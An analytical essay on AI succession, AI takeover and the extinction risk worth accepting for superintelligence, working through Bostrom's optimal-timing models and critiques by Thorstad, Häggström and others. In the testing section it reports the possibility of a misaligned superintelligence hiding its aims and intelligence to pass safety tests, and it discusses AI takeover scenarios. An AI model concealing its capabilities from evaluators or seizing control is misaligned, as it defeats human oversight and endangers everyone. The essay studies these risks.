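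This argument works better against the claim that we should be neutral between our values and whatever an AI happens to want, because ours are an accident of evolution and upbringing. A woman raised to be kind might have been cruel if she had grown up elsewhere, but that is no reason for her to be indifferent between kindness and cruelty. Similarly, we can prefer a future with friendship and justice to one devoted to paperclips. But we have supposed that the successors would have friendship and that their lives would go well. If they also treated each other justly, we would have little reason to object to them by our own values, unless one of those values was the survival of humanity.

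We should also leave some room for successors to disagree with us. Religious toleration would have horrified many Europeans in 1600, and we don't think their descendants should have kept their values.

### Peaceful and violent succession

AIs could replace humanity in ways that differ enormously for the people involved. If they killed us, eight billion people would have a complaint that doesn't depend on any preference for our species. If they took our land and energy but left us alive, we could still object to the theft, even if they put those resources to better use.

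AIs could also dispossess people without violence, by doing almost all paid work and outbidding them for land, housing and electricity until few couples could afford to raise a child. Hendrycks warns that AIs could replace humanity if people stand by while economic forces erode their influence. Couples who couldn't afford children would not have freely chosen to remain childless, even though nobody forced them to. Succession is consensual only if people who reject it can go on living and having children, with enough resources and legal protection to make this a real option.

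Humanity is very unlikely to go extinct by consent, because everyone, in every community, would eventually have to choose to have no human children. If a single town of a few thousand people kept having children, and their descendants did too, the species would survive. So anyone who predicts that AIs will replace every human is probably predicting that at least some people won't have much choice.

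If everyone really did choose to be replaced, most defences of favouring humanity would give little reason to object. Nobody would have attacked us, so it would make little sense to ask which side people were on. Partiality might even give people a reason to favour the successors, who could be the artificial children they had raised and loved. The argument from humanity's final value would still apply in full, because humanity would be gone all the same. A religious duty like the one Riedener finds in Aquinas would also apply, because it concerns what humanity does as well as what others do to it.

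Someone who objects to peaceful succession by flourishing AIs must therefore rely mainly on the value of humanity itself, or on a duty to continue it. Either gives us a reason to have some children and to help others who want them, but hardly gives anyone a right to make people have children. So even those convinced that humanity is valuable for its own sake may have to let it end if nobody is willing to continue it.

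### The dispute about utilitarians in AI companies

Whether succession would be consensual may depend on who controls advanced AI. In September 2026, AI Frontiers published an essay arguing that utilitarians in AI companies are a threat to humanity. *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* attributes the essay to Hendrycks, though the essay uses "we" throughout, so he may have had co-authors. It recommends his own theory, Eigenism, as an alternative to utilitarianism.

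Total utilitarianism could favour replacing humans with happier AIs. Hendrycks cites Andrew Critch's estimate that about a tenth of AI professionals would accept this because they think AI will be morally superior. He allows that the people he names at the companies may not want humans to die out, but he worries that some utilitarians would still accept a risk of extinction for a much happier universe. If the public voted to keep humans in control of society, a utilitarian who expected AIs to govern better might think the voters had locked in a bad future, and release AIs capable of taking over. Hendrycks calls this an insider threat. He suggests that once AI can do most AI research, and companies therefore depend less on particular employees, it may make sense for the US government to block the influence of such people.

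The evidence that anyone would do this is thin. Hendrycks claims that people from effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible, hold leading positions in alignment at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. Even if he is right, belonging to a movement doesn't show what someone would do after losing a vote. He also cites two writers who seem open to AI control. Matthew Adelstein wants to hand control to "philosophically reflective AIs", and Tom Davidson has written that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. But Davidson was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not with a democracy, as Hendrycks acknowledges. The essay connects both men with Forethought, a think tank, not an AI company.

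Hendrycks sees another sign of utilitarian priorities in how the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom used to run, sometimes distinguished risks to humans from risks to all intelligent life from Earth. But that distinction doesn't show which risk anyone cares about more, and people who want to protect humans in particular also need to make it.

The person who shared the essay on the forum disagreed with its conclusions but thought effective altruists needed a good answer to it. One commenter replied that the movement is "almost obsessively" concerned about human extinction, and added that a utilitarian could want humans to stay in control because AIs might have no wellbeing or might be miserable. Another thought that even someone who wants to create blissful AIs has to solve alignment first, since a superintelligence with arbitrary goals wouldn't aim at anyone's wellbeing.

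These replies show that utilitarians have good reasons to oppose a reckless takeover while so little is known about what AIs feel or want. But those reasons would largely disappear if researchers became confident that AIs were blissful and had good values. To oppose a takeover then, a utilitarian would have to rely on uncertainty about ethics or on a rule against overriding other people's decisions. Many utilitarians accept such rules, but nobody knows how many would keep to them with so much at stake.

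One commenter also accused Hendrycks of rejecting impartiality only because he dislikes its conclusions, and added that slave owners wouldn't have liked them either. The comparison is uncomfortable because humans aren't neutral judges of whether humans should survive. But slave owners were wronging people who already existed, whereas we don't wrong an AI that nobody has built by declining to let it replace us. The comparison will be harder to dismiss once there are conscious AIs who can ask for a share of the future.

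## How much extinction risk people now alive should accept for AI

Nearly everyone now alive will die within a century unless medicine improves enormously. If superintelligence could change that, someone who cares only about people now alive has a reason to build it, and might accept a large risk of extinction to do so. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to work out how large. He argued in earlier work that extinction would be terrible because it would prevent a vast future, but here he takes a person-affecting perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist.

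Bostrom thinks it is a mistake to compare building superintelligence with Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe. We aren't safe, since about 170,000 people die every day. He compares us instead to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill her at once, but without it she will probably die within months. Whether she should have it, and when, depends on how dangerous it is, how long she would live afterwards, and whether a better surgeon will be available next year. (She can also refuse, which most people can't do with AI.)

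### Forty years or 1,400

People now alive have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, permanently. In rich countries about 0.07% of such people die each year, and at that rate the average person would live another 1 / 0.0007 years, or about 1,400. If x is the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately, launching it now raises life expectancy compared with never launching it when

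(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is the same as x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

At a 97% risk, each of us would have a 3% chance of another 1,400 years, or 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 we would give up. The rule p < B / (B + L) gives the same answer, with a benefit (B) of 1,360 years and a loss (L) of 40.

The general formula allows for any death rates and for changes in the quality of life. Let m₀ be the annual risk of dying without superintelligence and m₁ the risk after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life in each case. Life expectancy is 1/m when the annual risk stays constant, so launching now is better than never launching when

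x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

| Life expectancy after success | Life equally good | Life twice as good | Life ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

In the 60-year row, superintelligence adds only 20 years of life, perhaps because it cures many diseases but not ageing. If it added only five years and made life no better, the limit would be 11%.

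Nobody has good evidence about what medicine a superintelligence could develop, but doubts about the 1,400 years lower the highest acceptable risk less than we might expect. If success had only a one-in-ten chance of bringing 1,400 years and otherwise brought 60, the average would be 194 years and the highest acceptable risk would still be 79%. A small chance of a huge benefit dominates this calculation, as it did with the 10^58 future lives.

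### Waiting for safer AI

A patient who could have the same operation more safely next year may do better to wait. Bostrom therefore adds the possibility that safety research reduces the risk over time. If the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a constant rate r, it is p₀e^(−rt) after t years. (If research removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, r = −ln(1 − g).) A person's life expectancy, if the launch happens after t years, is

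E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁.

The first part is the number of years the person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best time to launch is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or immediately if this comes out negative.

Suppose the risk is 20% and research halves it every year. Waiting one year cuts the risk by ten percentage points, while only about 2.5% of people die of other causes in the meantime, so the wait is well worth it. A second year cuts the risk by another five points. A third would cut it by only 2.5 points, about the same as the share of people who would die during that year. The best delay is 2.6 years, by which time the risk is a little over 3%.

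*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delays for many other combinations, including these:

| Annual fall in risk | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% | Risk starts at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
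| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and research reduces it slowly but steadily. Very fast research is soon done, and there is usually little point in waiting for research that achieves almost nothing.

The 97% limit therefore applies only if waiting does not reduce the risk. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, we should launch only once the risk has fallen to about 19%. If research halves the risk each year, we should launch only once it has fallen to about 3%. Someone who thinks safety research works can accept Bostrom's model and still regard a 20% risk as far too high.

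### Impatience and caution

Many people would rather have a good thing now than in thirty years, a preference economists represent with a discount rate. At 3% a year, a year of life three decades away counts for about 40% as much as this year, and a year two centuries away counts for almost nothing. The 1,400-year life is then worth about 33 undiscounted years, and the 40-year life about 18. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%.

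Caution matters too. Ten more years are probably worth more to someone who would otherwise live 30 than to someone who would otherwise live 1,390. Bostrom represents this with a standard utility function,

u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1 − γ),

where x is the number of years, adjusted for discounting and quality, and γ measures how quickly extra years lose their value. He uses γ = 0.26, a typical figure from studies of how people value length of life.

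We can use his formulas and results to work out the highest risk at which launching is better than waiting any longer. Each row below keeps the assumptions of the row above and adds one. The last row assumes that the risk starts at 50% if it falls at all.

| Assumption added | Risk never falls | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 97% | 19% | 3% |
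| 3% discount rate | 44% | 15% | 3% |
| Life after success is twice as good | 72% | 25% | 5% |
| Extra years lose value (γ = 0.26) | 61% | 21% | 4% |

People who disagree about impatience and caution get very different answers if the risk never falls, but almost the same answer if safety research halves the risk every year. So the speed of that research usually matters more than how we value a longer life.

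Even an infinitely good life after success wouldn't justify launching advanced AI however high the risk, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy that life. With a 3% discount rate and an extinction risk that falls by 10% a year, we should still wait until the risk is below about 34%.

A higher discount rate can also shorten the best delay, because an impatient person wants the benefits of AI sooner. Suppose life after success would be twice as good, and the extinction risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The best delay is then 7.7 years with a discount rate of 1.5%, and 5.7 years with a rate of 5%.

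Bostrom's cautious person isn't very cautious, however. With γ = 0.26, someone would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying today, but would accept the gamble if the chance of dying was just under 40%. Many people would think that reckless. The studies behind this figure ask people about ordinary lifespans, so it may be a poor guide to how they would feel about risking death for another thousand years of life.

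### Moving quickly, then pausing

The discussion so far has assumed that safety research moves at the same speed before and after someone builds the dangerous system. Bostrom thinks it would speed up greatly once researchers could study the system itself. He therefore separates the time before developers have artificial general intelligence, or AGI (which he doesn't distinguish sharply from superintelligence), from any pause between building it and deploying it widely.

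In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after the system exists, then at 25% a year for another year. It then falls at 5% or 10% a year for five years, and at 2% a year after that. The first 3.6 months remove about 30% of the risk. The same reduction would take seven years at the rate of 5% a year that applies before the system exists.

In one scenario, AGI is available today and progress in the five-year period is 5% a year. If the risk starts at 5%, the best pause is 3.6 months. If it starts at 20% or 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, and at 80% or more it is 6.3 years.

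When developers can also choose how quickly they reach AGI, it is often best to hurry. Suppose AGI would normally arrive in ten years, the risk starts at 50%, and research before then reduces it by 5% a year. Developers should then build AGI immediately if they can, and pause for 1.3 years afterward. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The best pauses of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years end exactly when Bostrom assumes that research slows down. If research stayed fast for five years instead of one, the best pause could be much longer. The advice to keep the pause brief therefore depends on a guess, which nobody has yet been able to test, about how soon research on a finished system would stop producing large gains.

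Hurrying is also a bad idea if the pause never comes. In the ten-year example, a company that rushed to AGI and launched without pausing would take a 50% risk, whereas ten years of ordinary research would have reduced the risk to 30%. Bostrom thinks the most attractive pause is one in which the leading company uses up its lead over its rivals, partly because such a pause ends by itself when they catch up. But he notes that leads are only a few months, less than the 1.3 years his model often favours.

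He also lists ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and discredit later pauses, push the work into military projects, or become a permanent ban. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during the pause, causing AI to advance explosively when the pause ended. These are reasons to design a pause carefully, but they apply less to a short pause after the system exists than to a long one before.

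### Testing before launch

Bostrom also models a case where nobody knows how dangerous the new system is, but developers can learn more by testing it. When the system first exists, its chance of killing everyone could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely. Developers test the system each time research has reduced this risk by a further 20%, and the chance that it fails a test equals the risk at that moment.

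Before the first test, the average risk is 40%. If the system passes, we should lower our estimate to about 24%, and if it fails, we should raise it to about 64%. We can't tell a 10% risk from a 20% risk with one test, since systems of both kinds usually pass. But repeating the test works well for picking out the most dangerous systems.

The best plan is then a rule for when to launch given the results so far, rather than a fixed date. In one scenario, AGI arrives after five years and research reduces the risk by 10% a year for most of the time. Testing in this scenario lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, where AGI is available today, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 but raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Good results let developers launch sooner, and in the model the time saved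 is worth the extra risk.

All this assumes that dangerous systems are more likely than safe ones to fail tests. Häggström warns in *Full speed ahead!* that a misaligned superintelligence may understand its situation well enough to hide its aims and its intelligence. If the most dangerous systems are also the best at passing tests, we might learn very little from a pass. Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

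### Who gains from haste?

When success brought only twenty more years, the gamble was good for a sick woman of 80 but bad for her great-grandson. If it brought 1,400 years, they would disagree much less, because even he should accept a risk of up to about 95%. But they might still disagree about when to launch, because she could die during a delay that he would easily survive.

Bostrom argues that prioritarians, who give extra weight to the worse off, should generally favour an earlier launch, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and more to gain. He finds that people in rich countries have more years left on average than people in poor countries, even though poor countries have younger populations.

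The old have fewer years left than the young but have already lived more, so whether they are worse off depends on which we compare. Bostrom imagines a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30. A single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. He doubts that having lived less so far gives the ten-year-old a stronger claim to it, and concludes that years already lived are the wrong thing to count.

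Someone might instead think about 70 years make a full life and later years add little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and agrees that it would make the best launch date much later. The young would have a great deal to lose from a failed launch, and the old would have little to gain from a successful one.

Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks extra years seem unattractive mainly when they bring illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might prevent. He notes that even now, in one study, more than two-thirds of hospital patients over 80 would trade at most a month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but weak evidence that anyone would value their thousandth year as much as their fiftieth.

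Bostrom's models assume that everyone would get the longer life, which some readers of his paper doubted. Suppose only one person in ten gets 1,400 years and the rest still get 40. Average life expectancy if the launch succeeds is then 176 years, so launching raises the average as long as the risk of extinction is below 77%. But nine people in ten would be risking their lives without gaining any extra years. If the poor were among them, prioritarians would have a strong reason to oppose the launch.

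### Higher incomes instead of longer lives

The economist Charles Jones has studied a similar trade-off in which the main benefit is economic growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), as Bostrom summarises it, a utilitarian planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. The total risk therefore grows for as long as the AI runs, whereas in Bostrom's analysis it all comes at launch.

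As a simplified example, suppose AI raises everyone's income by 10% a year and has a 1% chance of killing everyone each year. A year of life at today's income has a wellbeing of 6, and each 10% rise in income adds 0.1 to every later year. At first, running the AI for another year adds 0.1 to each later year, while the extinction risk reduces each year's expected wellbeing by 1% of 6, or 0.06, so it is worth continuing. After 40 years, wellbeing has risen to 10. Another year would still add 0.1, but the expected loss is now 1% of 10, which is also 0.1, so the planner should stop. By then, the cumulative risk of extinction is about 33%.

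Now suppose a 10% rise in income matters only half as much to people who are twice as rich. The planner should then stop running the AI after about four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%, although the AI and its dangers are the same as before. Jones finds that the best running time is highly sensitive to how quickly extra income loses its value.

He also finds that the planner should tolerate much more risk if AI lowers death rates as well, because a second decade of healthy life may be worth nearly as much as the first, while extra goods such as a second car are worth less. Bostrom's simplest model is an extreme case, because its whole benefit comes from longer life. Someone who expects AI to make us rich but not to cure ageing should therefore accept far less risk than Bostrom allows.

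Growth also affects how much we should spend on safety. Robert Hall and Jones argued in 2007 that as societies get richer, extra consumption loses value faster than extra years of life do, so societies should spend a larger share of their income on health. In 2016 Jones argued that it can even be best to restrain growth or redirect research towards saving lives.

With the same round numbers, if a 10% rise in income matters half as much once people are twice as rich, it is worth permanently giving up about 6% of today's income to remove a single 1% risk of extinction. Once incomes have doubled, it is worth giving up about 12%. These figures count only the value of people's own lives and consumption, so even people with no concern for future generations could have reason to spend a great deal on making AI safe.

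### If doom is nearly certain

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. They want nations to enforce a global treaty, with no end date, banning advanced AI, the computing infrastructure it needs, and research into better algorithms. Bostrom notes that they nevertheless seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, perhaps with the help of genetically engineered geniuses.

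In response to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom points out that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. But his own models can support a very long halt if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger. If the risk is 99% and never falls, launching superintelligence lowers life expectancy, so it is best never to launch. If the risk starts at 99% and falls by 1% a year, the best delay is 35.5 years without discounting and 97 years with a 3% discount rate. If it falls by only 0.1% a year, the best delays are 58 and 825 years, respectively.

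For anyone now alive, a delay of 825 years amounts to a permanent ban, unless medicine greatly extends their lives without AI. So someone who cares only about people now alive can still support a ban if they think the danger is extreme and research hardly reduces it.

Bostrom gets a different result when he assumes that research speeds up once AGI exists. If AGI is available today, he finds that the best pause is only 6.3 years, even when the risk starts at 99%. The risk at launch would still be about 40%. This result depends on his assumption that 16 months of work on the finished system would nearly halve the risk, whatever its starting level. Yudkowsky and Soares would surely reject that assumption. If nobody understands how to align a superintelligence, having one to study might not help much, and studying it could be dangerous.

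Their near-certainty is also hard to justify, and far above the 10% median in the AI Impacts survey. But we needn't share their confidence to want a long delay. Even Bostrom's undiscounted model favours waiting more than nine years if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

### Other ways to live longer, and worse ways to fail

Several readers objected that Bostrom treats superintelligence as almost our only hope of a much longer life. Better medicine might slow ageing without it, and some people hope to be revived by future doctors through cryonics, the preservation of people at very low temperatures after death. These alternatives would give people more reason to delay superintelligence, just as a patient has more reason to delay surgery if a new drug might cure her without it.

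To include this objection in the simple model, suppose each person has a 10% chance of living 1,400 years without superintelligence. Life expectancy without it is then 176 years instead of 40, and the highest acceptable risk in a choice between superintelligence now and never falls from 97% to 87%. If the chance is 50%, the limit falls to 49%.

Bostrom considers what happens if death rates fall before the launch, but he doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is. In the scenario where AGI is available today, a fall to the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3 if the risk starts at 50%, and from 6.3 to 26.4 if it starts at 99%. He replied to his readers that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics would be a good way to lengthen the best delay, though longevity research has been slow so far and hardly anyone signs up for cryonics. AI weaker than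 superintelligence might speed up medical research, which he counts as another reason to pause late.

In the models, death is also the worst possible outcome. Some readers pointed out that a powerful AI, or the people who controlled it, could keep others alive in misery. If failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as success would be good, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to just under 49%. On the other hand, Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the acceptable risk of *misalignment* could be higher than that of extinction. This is reassuring only if the survivors would have lives worth living.

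### What people want besides a long life

In one reader's example, we can give 3% of people another 1,400 years by killing the other 97%. The survivors would gain slightly more years in total than the dead would lose, just as people would gain slightly more years than they lose on average if they all took a 97% risk of dying together. Almost everyone would find this deal monstrous. Yet it seems better in one way than a 97% chance that everyone dies, because some people would be certain to survive, and they could have children and carry on what we value.

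Bostrom replied that his simple model shows only that launching a superintelligence would raise life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also said that killing people at random may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the results are equally good. Both replies are reasonable, but in making them Bostrom concedes that we can't decide how much risk to accept just by adding up expected years of life. And if it matters morally that an act would kill people, the risk that launching would kill them should count too.

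Häggström objects that most people don't care only about how long and how well they live. He suggests asking an ordinary person what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. He expects them to reject 95%, 20% and even 1%, and to think the question absurd.

If he is right, their answer needs explaining. Someone who would accept no more than a 1% risk of losing 40 years in return for 1,400 must think the extra 1,360 years are worth less than five more months of ordinary life. Some people may think that, perhaps because they would dread outliving the world they know. But others would probably refuse because losing the gamble would also kill their children and end everything they hope will outlast them.

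Bostrom thinks people's concerns for one another may roughly cancel out. A grandmother might want to delay AI for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want to hurry it for hers. This works for love between people now alive, but not for a wish that humanity should continue, because there is no opposite wish to cancel it. When readers raised this objection, Bostrom answered that people don't seem to care much about the far future, since governments spend far more on present citizens than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste. But someone can care much less about future people than about present ones and still care a great deal about whether any will exist.

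Even a modest concern for humanity's future can greatly lower the risk people would accept. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. People who cared only about their own life expectancy would launch after 9.4 years, at a risk of about 19%. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that life expectancy, they could wait nearly 20 years, by which time the risk would be about 6%.

People who control AI may be less willing to wait. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) weighs the danger of launching superintelligence against the protection it could give from other disasters, and concludes that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent. Binder adds that selfish people should accept even higher risks. Better safety techniques might therefore fail to make us safer if they encourage such people to launch when they would otherwise have waited.

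Häggström also accuses Bostrom of a *motte-and-bailey*, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim would be that we should hurry towards superintelligence, and the modest one that this follows if we count only the interests of people now alive. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and postpone the one that includes future generations, and he complains that the paper doesn't mention consent.

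Bostrom writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". In a note introducing the online version, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, and says that deciding which date is best overall would mean considering other important factors too. He told critics that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks its implications are worth working out because it may be part of the truth.

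That is a good reason to do the calculations, and philosophers often explore views they don't hold. But Häggström has a point about how people will use the calculations. The comparison with surgery is much easier to remember than the assumption that only existing people count, and a company that wants to hurry could quote the comparison without mentioning the assumption.

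## Weighing delay against extinction risk for the long-term future

Bostrom's case for an early launch counts only people now alive. If we also count everyone who could live after them, delay at first looks even worse. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) points out that stars are burning with nobody there to use their energy. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10^13 of them. If engineers could use each star to run 10^42 computer operations a second, and simulating a human mind takes about 10^17, the supercluster could support 10^38 simulated people at a time. Each second of delay in settling it would then lose about 10^29 lives, each a century long. Even if only people with biological bodies count, and ten billion could live around each star, the loss is more than ten trillion lives a second, compared with about two deaths a second on Earth.

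Bostrom argues that reducing extinction risk should take priority over developing technology quickly, because galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay we could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades. Suppose the future would last a billion years and every year would be equally good. A ten-year delay would lose ten of those years, or one part in 100 million. Extinction would lose all of them, so reducing its risk by one percentage point would gain an expected ten million years. On these figures, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than one in 100 million.

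Bostrom later turned this into a rule of thumb called *maxipok*, under which someone who wants to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Such catastrophes include permanent subjugation by machines as well as extinction. The rule gives almost no weight to people who die waiting for better medicine, because they are so few compared with those who might live later.

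Maxipok can also favour speed, if waiting adds more extinction risk from other causes than it removes from AI. Humanity could, for example, die out in a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic while researchers are still making AI safer.

### A long future that may never come

Bostrom's calculation assumes that if humanity gets through the present danger, it will probably have its billion years. The philosopher David Thorstad questions this in *High risk, low reward*. He starts with a simple model from Toby Ord, in which each century of human existence has the same value, v, and humanity has the same chance, r, of going extinct in every century. Its chance of surviving two centuries is (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

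v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 20%, the future is worth only four centuries. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose we reduce this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without changing the risk in later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. If we do survive it, we get v for this century and v(1 − r)/r for the ones after, which adds up to v/r. The gain is therefore

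fr × v/r = fv.

The answer doesn't depend on the level of risk, because a higher risk means more danger to remove but less future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human existence, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Removing it completely is worth only one century.

Reducing extinction risk now is worth less if the risk will stay high. If it will stay at 20% a century, removing one percentage point of it now is worth about five years of human existence, not ten million. Yet people who think the risk is high usually take that as a reason to care more about reducing it. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

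If extinction risk stays constant at 20% a century, a ten-year delay is not negligible. Suppose safe AI would make every year twice as good, and the delay would make AI one percentage point safer. The gain from the delay would then roughly equal the loss. On Bostrom's figures, the gain would be a million times the loss.

Half a century of existence for the whole human race is still very valuable and could justify a large effort to make AI safe. But Thorstad's result undermines the claim that such an effort is astronomically more important than fighting poverty or disease. A donation that lowers the risk by one in a trillion gains a trillionth of a century's value, and Thorstad thinks lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

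### What if the future gets better?

Later centuries might be worth more than this one, because there may be more people and they may live better. Thorstad calculates how much this would raise the value of reducing risk. The table gives the value of reducing this century's risk by a tenth, in multiples of the present century's value.

| How value grows | Risk of 20% a century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
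|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| In step with time | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| With the square of time | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| With the cube of time | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

Cubic growth would make sense if people spread into space in every direction at a constant speed. Thorstad doubts they would, partly because demographers expect the world's population to shrink. In any case, the enormous numbers appear only when the risk is low. At 20% a century, humanity probably won't last long enough to see much of the growth. Even lowering the risk in every century wouldn't help much. Permanently reducing it by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, would gain five-ninths of a century.

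*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that advanced technology might create enormous wellbeing in a short time, so the future could be immensely valuable even if humanity is doomed in the long run. This is possible if digital minds can fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. But this argument supports speed at least as much as safety, because someone who expects a short but immensely valuable future has a reason to start it soon. The paper partly concedes this when it suggests that speeding up space development might then matter more.

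### Will the danger pass?

The best defence of Bostrom's conclusion is that the risk is high now but won't stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that many civilisations might pass through a "time of perils", when they have the technology to destroy themselves but haven't yet learned to control it. Those that survive it would be fairly safe afterwards.

Suppose the dangerous period lasts N centuries, including this one, with a risk of r in each, and the risk then falls permanently to s. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is now worth

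fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s.

The first part is the gain during the dangerous period, which is never more than one century. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of the safe future, and this can be huge. With a risk of 20% a century during the dangerous period, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth the following number of centuries:

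| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend and a long, happy life follows, she should do almost anything to get through it. If it lasts a year, she has practically no chance of surviving, so she might as well enjoy the days she has.

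The argument for putting safety first therefore holds only if the danger ends soon and very little risk remains afterward. Thorstad examines three reasons to expect this and finds none strong enough.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. It might, for example, become more united and so care more about dangers that threaten everyone. But Thorstad points out that two countries each already contain more than 15% of the world's people. Uniting the world would multiply the number of people each of their governments cares about by less than seven, and he thinks the risk has to fall by far more than that. His argument seems a little hasty, because a united world would also have no arms races. Still, nobody has explained why we should expect such unity within a century or two.

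Leopold Aschenbrenner hopes that wealth will make us safer. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In his economic model, this can drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the worst dangers come from new technology, including technology meant to protect us, such as a machine for deflecting asteroids that could also push them towards the Earth. Countries also tend to leave each other to pay for global safety.

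Settling other planets would protect us well against asteroids and volcanoes. EA Forum's *Time of perils* cites Carl Shulman's view that wealth and technology will make us immune to natural disasters as one reason the risk may approach zero within a few centuries. But Ord puts the natural risk at only one in 10,000 per century. Most of the one-in-six total risk he estimates comes from people, and a colony on Mars would be unlikely to stop a superintelligence that had conquered the Earth.

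### Could AI make us safe?

Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period, because the question is too big for his paper. That possibility is probably the most important one for anyone deciding whether to build superintelligence. An aligned system might design vaccines within hours, monitor every laboratory that could make a virus, and verify treaties that nobody can verify now.

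Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) explains how AI could make such protection last. Human institutions drift as members die and successors change their minds. An AI that enforced a constitution could make exact copies of itself, keep backups in many places, and compare itself with the original to check that its goals hadn't changed. A ban on engineered plagues might then hold for millions of years.

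Using advanced AI to prevent catastrophes is the most promising way for extinction risk to fall as far and as fast as Bostrom's argument requires, but it is speculative. Someone has to solve alignment first. Attackers would have AI too, and making a new virus may be easier than stopping everyone else from making one. An AI powerful enough to prevent every catastrophe could also enforce a permanent tyranny.

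If aligned AI would end the other dangers, we have two reasons that pull in different directions. A failed launch would be disastrous, because it would lose the whole of a safe future. But every year without AI leaves us exposed to whatever else might kill us. We can work out the best compromise if we care only about the chance of reaching that future. Let b be the annual risk of extinction from other causes, and suppose research reduces the risk from AI at a constant rate k. We should wait until the risk from AI has fallen to

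b / (b + k).

Suppose the risk from AI starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of what remains each year, so that k is about 0.105.

| Other extinction risk each year | Best delay | Risk from AI at launch |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 94 years | 0.001% |
| 0.1% | 29 years | 0.9% |
| 1% | 8 years | 9% |
| 3% | None | 20% |

The top row is Ord's estimate for natural disasters alone. With the same starting risk and progress in research, Bostrom's model for people now alive gave a best delay of eight months. So the best delays from the two perspectives differ by decades if the other dangers are small, but not if they are large.

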